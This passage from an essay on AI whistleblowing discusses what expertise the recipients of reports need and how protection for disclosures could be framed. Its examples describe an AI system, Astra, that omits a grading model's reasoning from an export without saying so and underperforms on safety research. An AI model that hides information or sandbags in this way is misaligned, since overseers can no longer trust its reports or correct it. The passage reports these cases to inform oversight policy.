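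The recipient of a report also needs technical expertise. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had reported the incident in which Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of an export and decided not to mention the omission. A fraud investigator might mistake this for a software bug, but someone who understood these models would ask for the full transcript, including Astra's written reasoning, and for the rate of similar behaviour in other kinds of work. OpenAI established that Astra was underperforming on safety research only by comparing matched tasks, and a recipient without technical staff would be unlikely to request that comparison.

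A recipient also has to notice what is missing, as METR's investigators did with OpenAI's first transcripts. Few established whistleblower organisations have such skills, though they know a lot about law and security. Workers who approach one can ask it to bring in AI specialists from AIWI, according to AIWI's *Contact Hub*.

Even experts may disagree about whether a danger is real. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government might run a single project to build human-level AI, points out that this could make a "substantial and specific danger" hard to prove. It describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help an engineer whose evidence is worrying but incomplete. It would also cover a great many disclosures, since someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone could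 believe that almost any leak that might slow a company down would reduce the risk. This standard is therefore easier to defend for confidential reports to an expert authority than for disclosures to the press.
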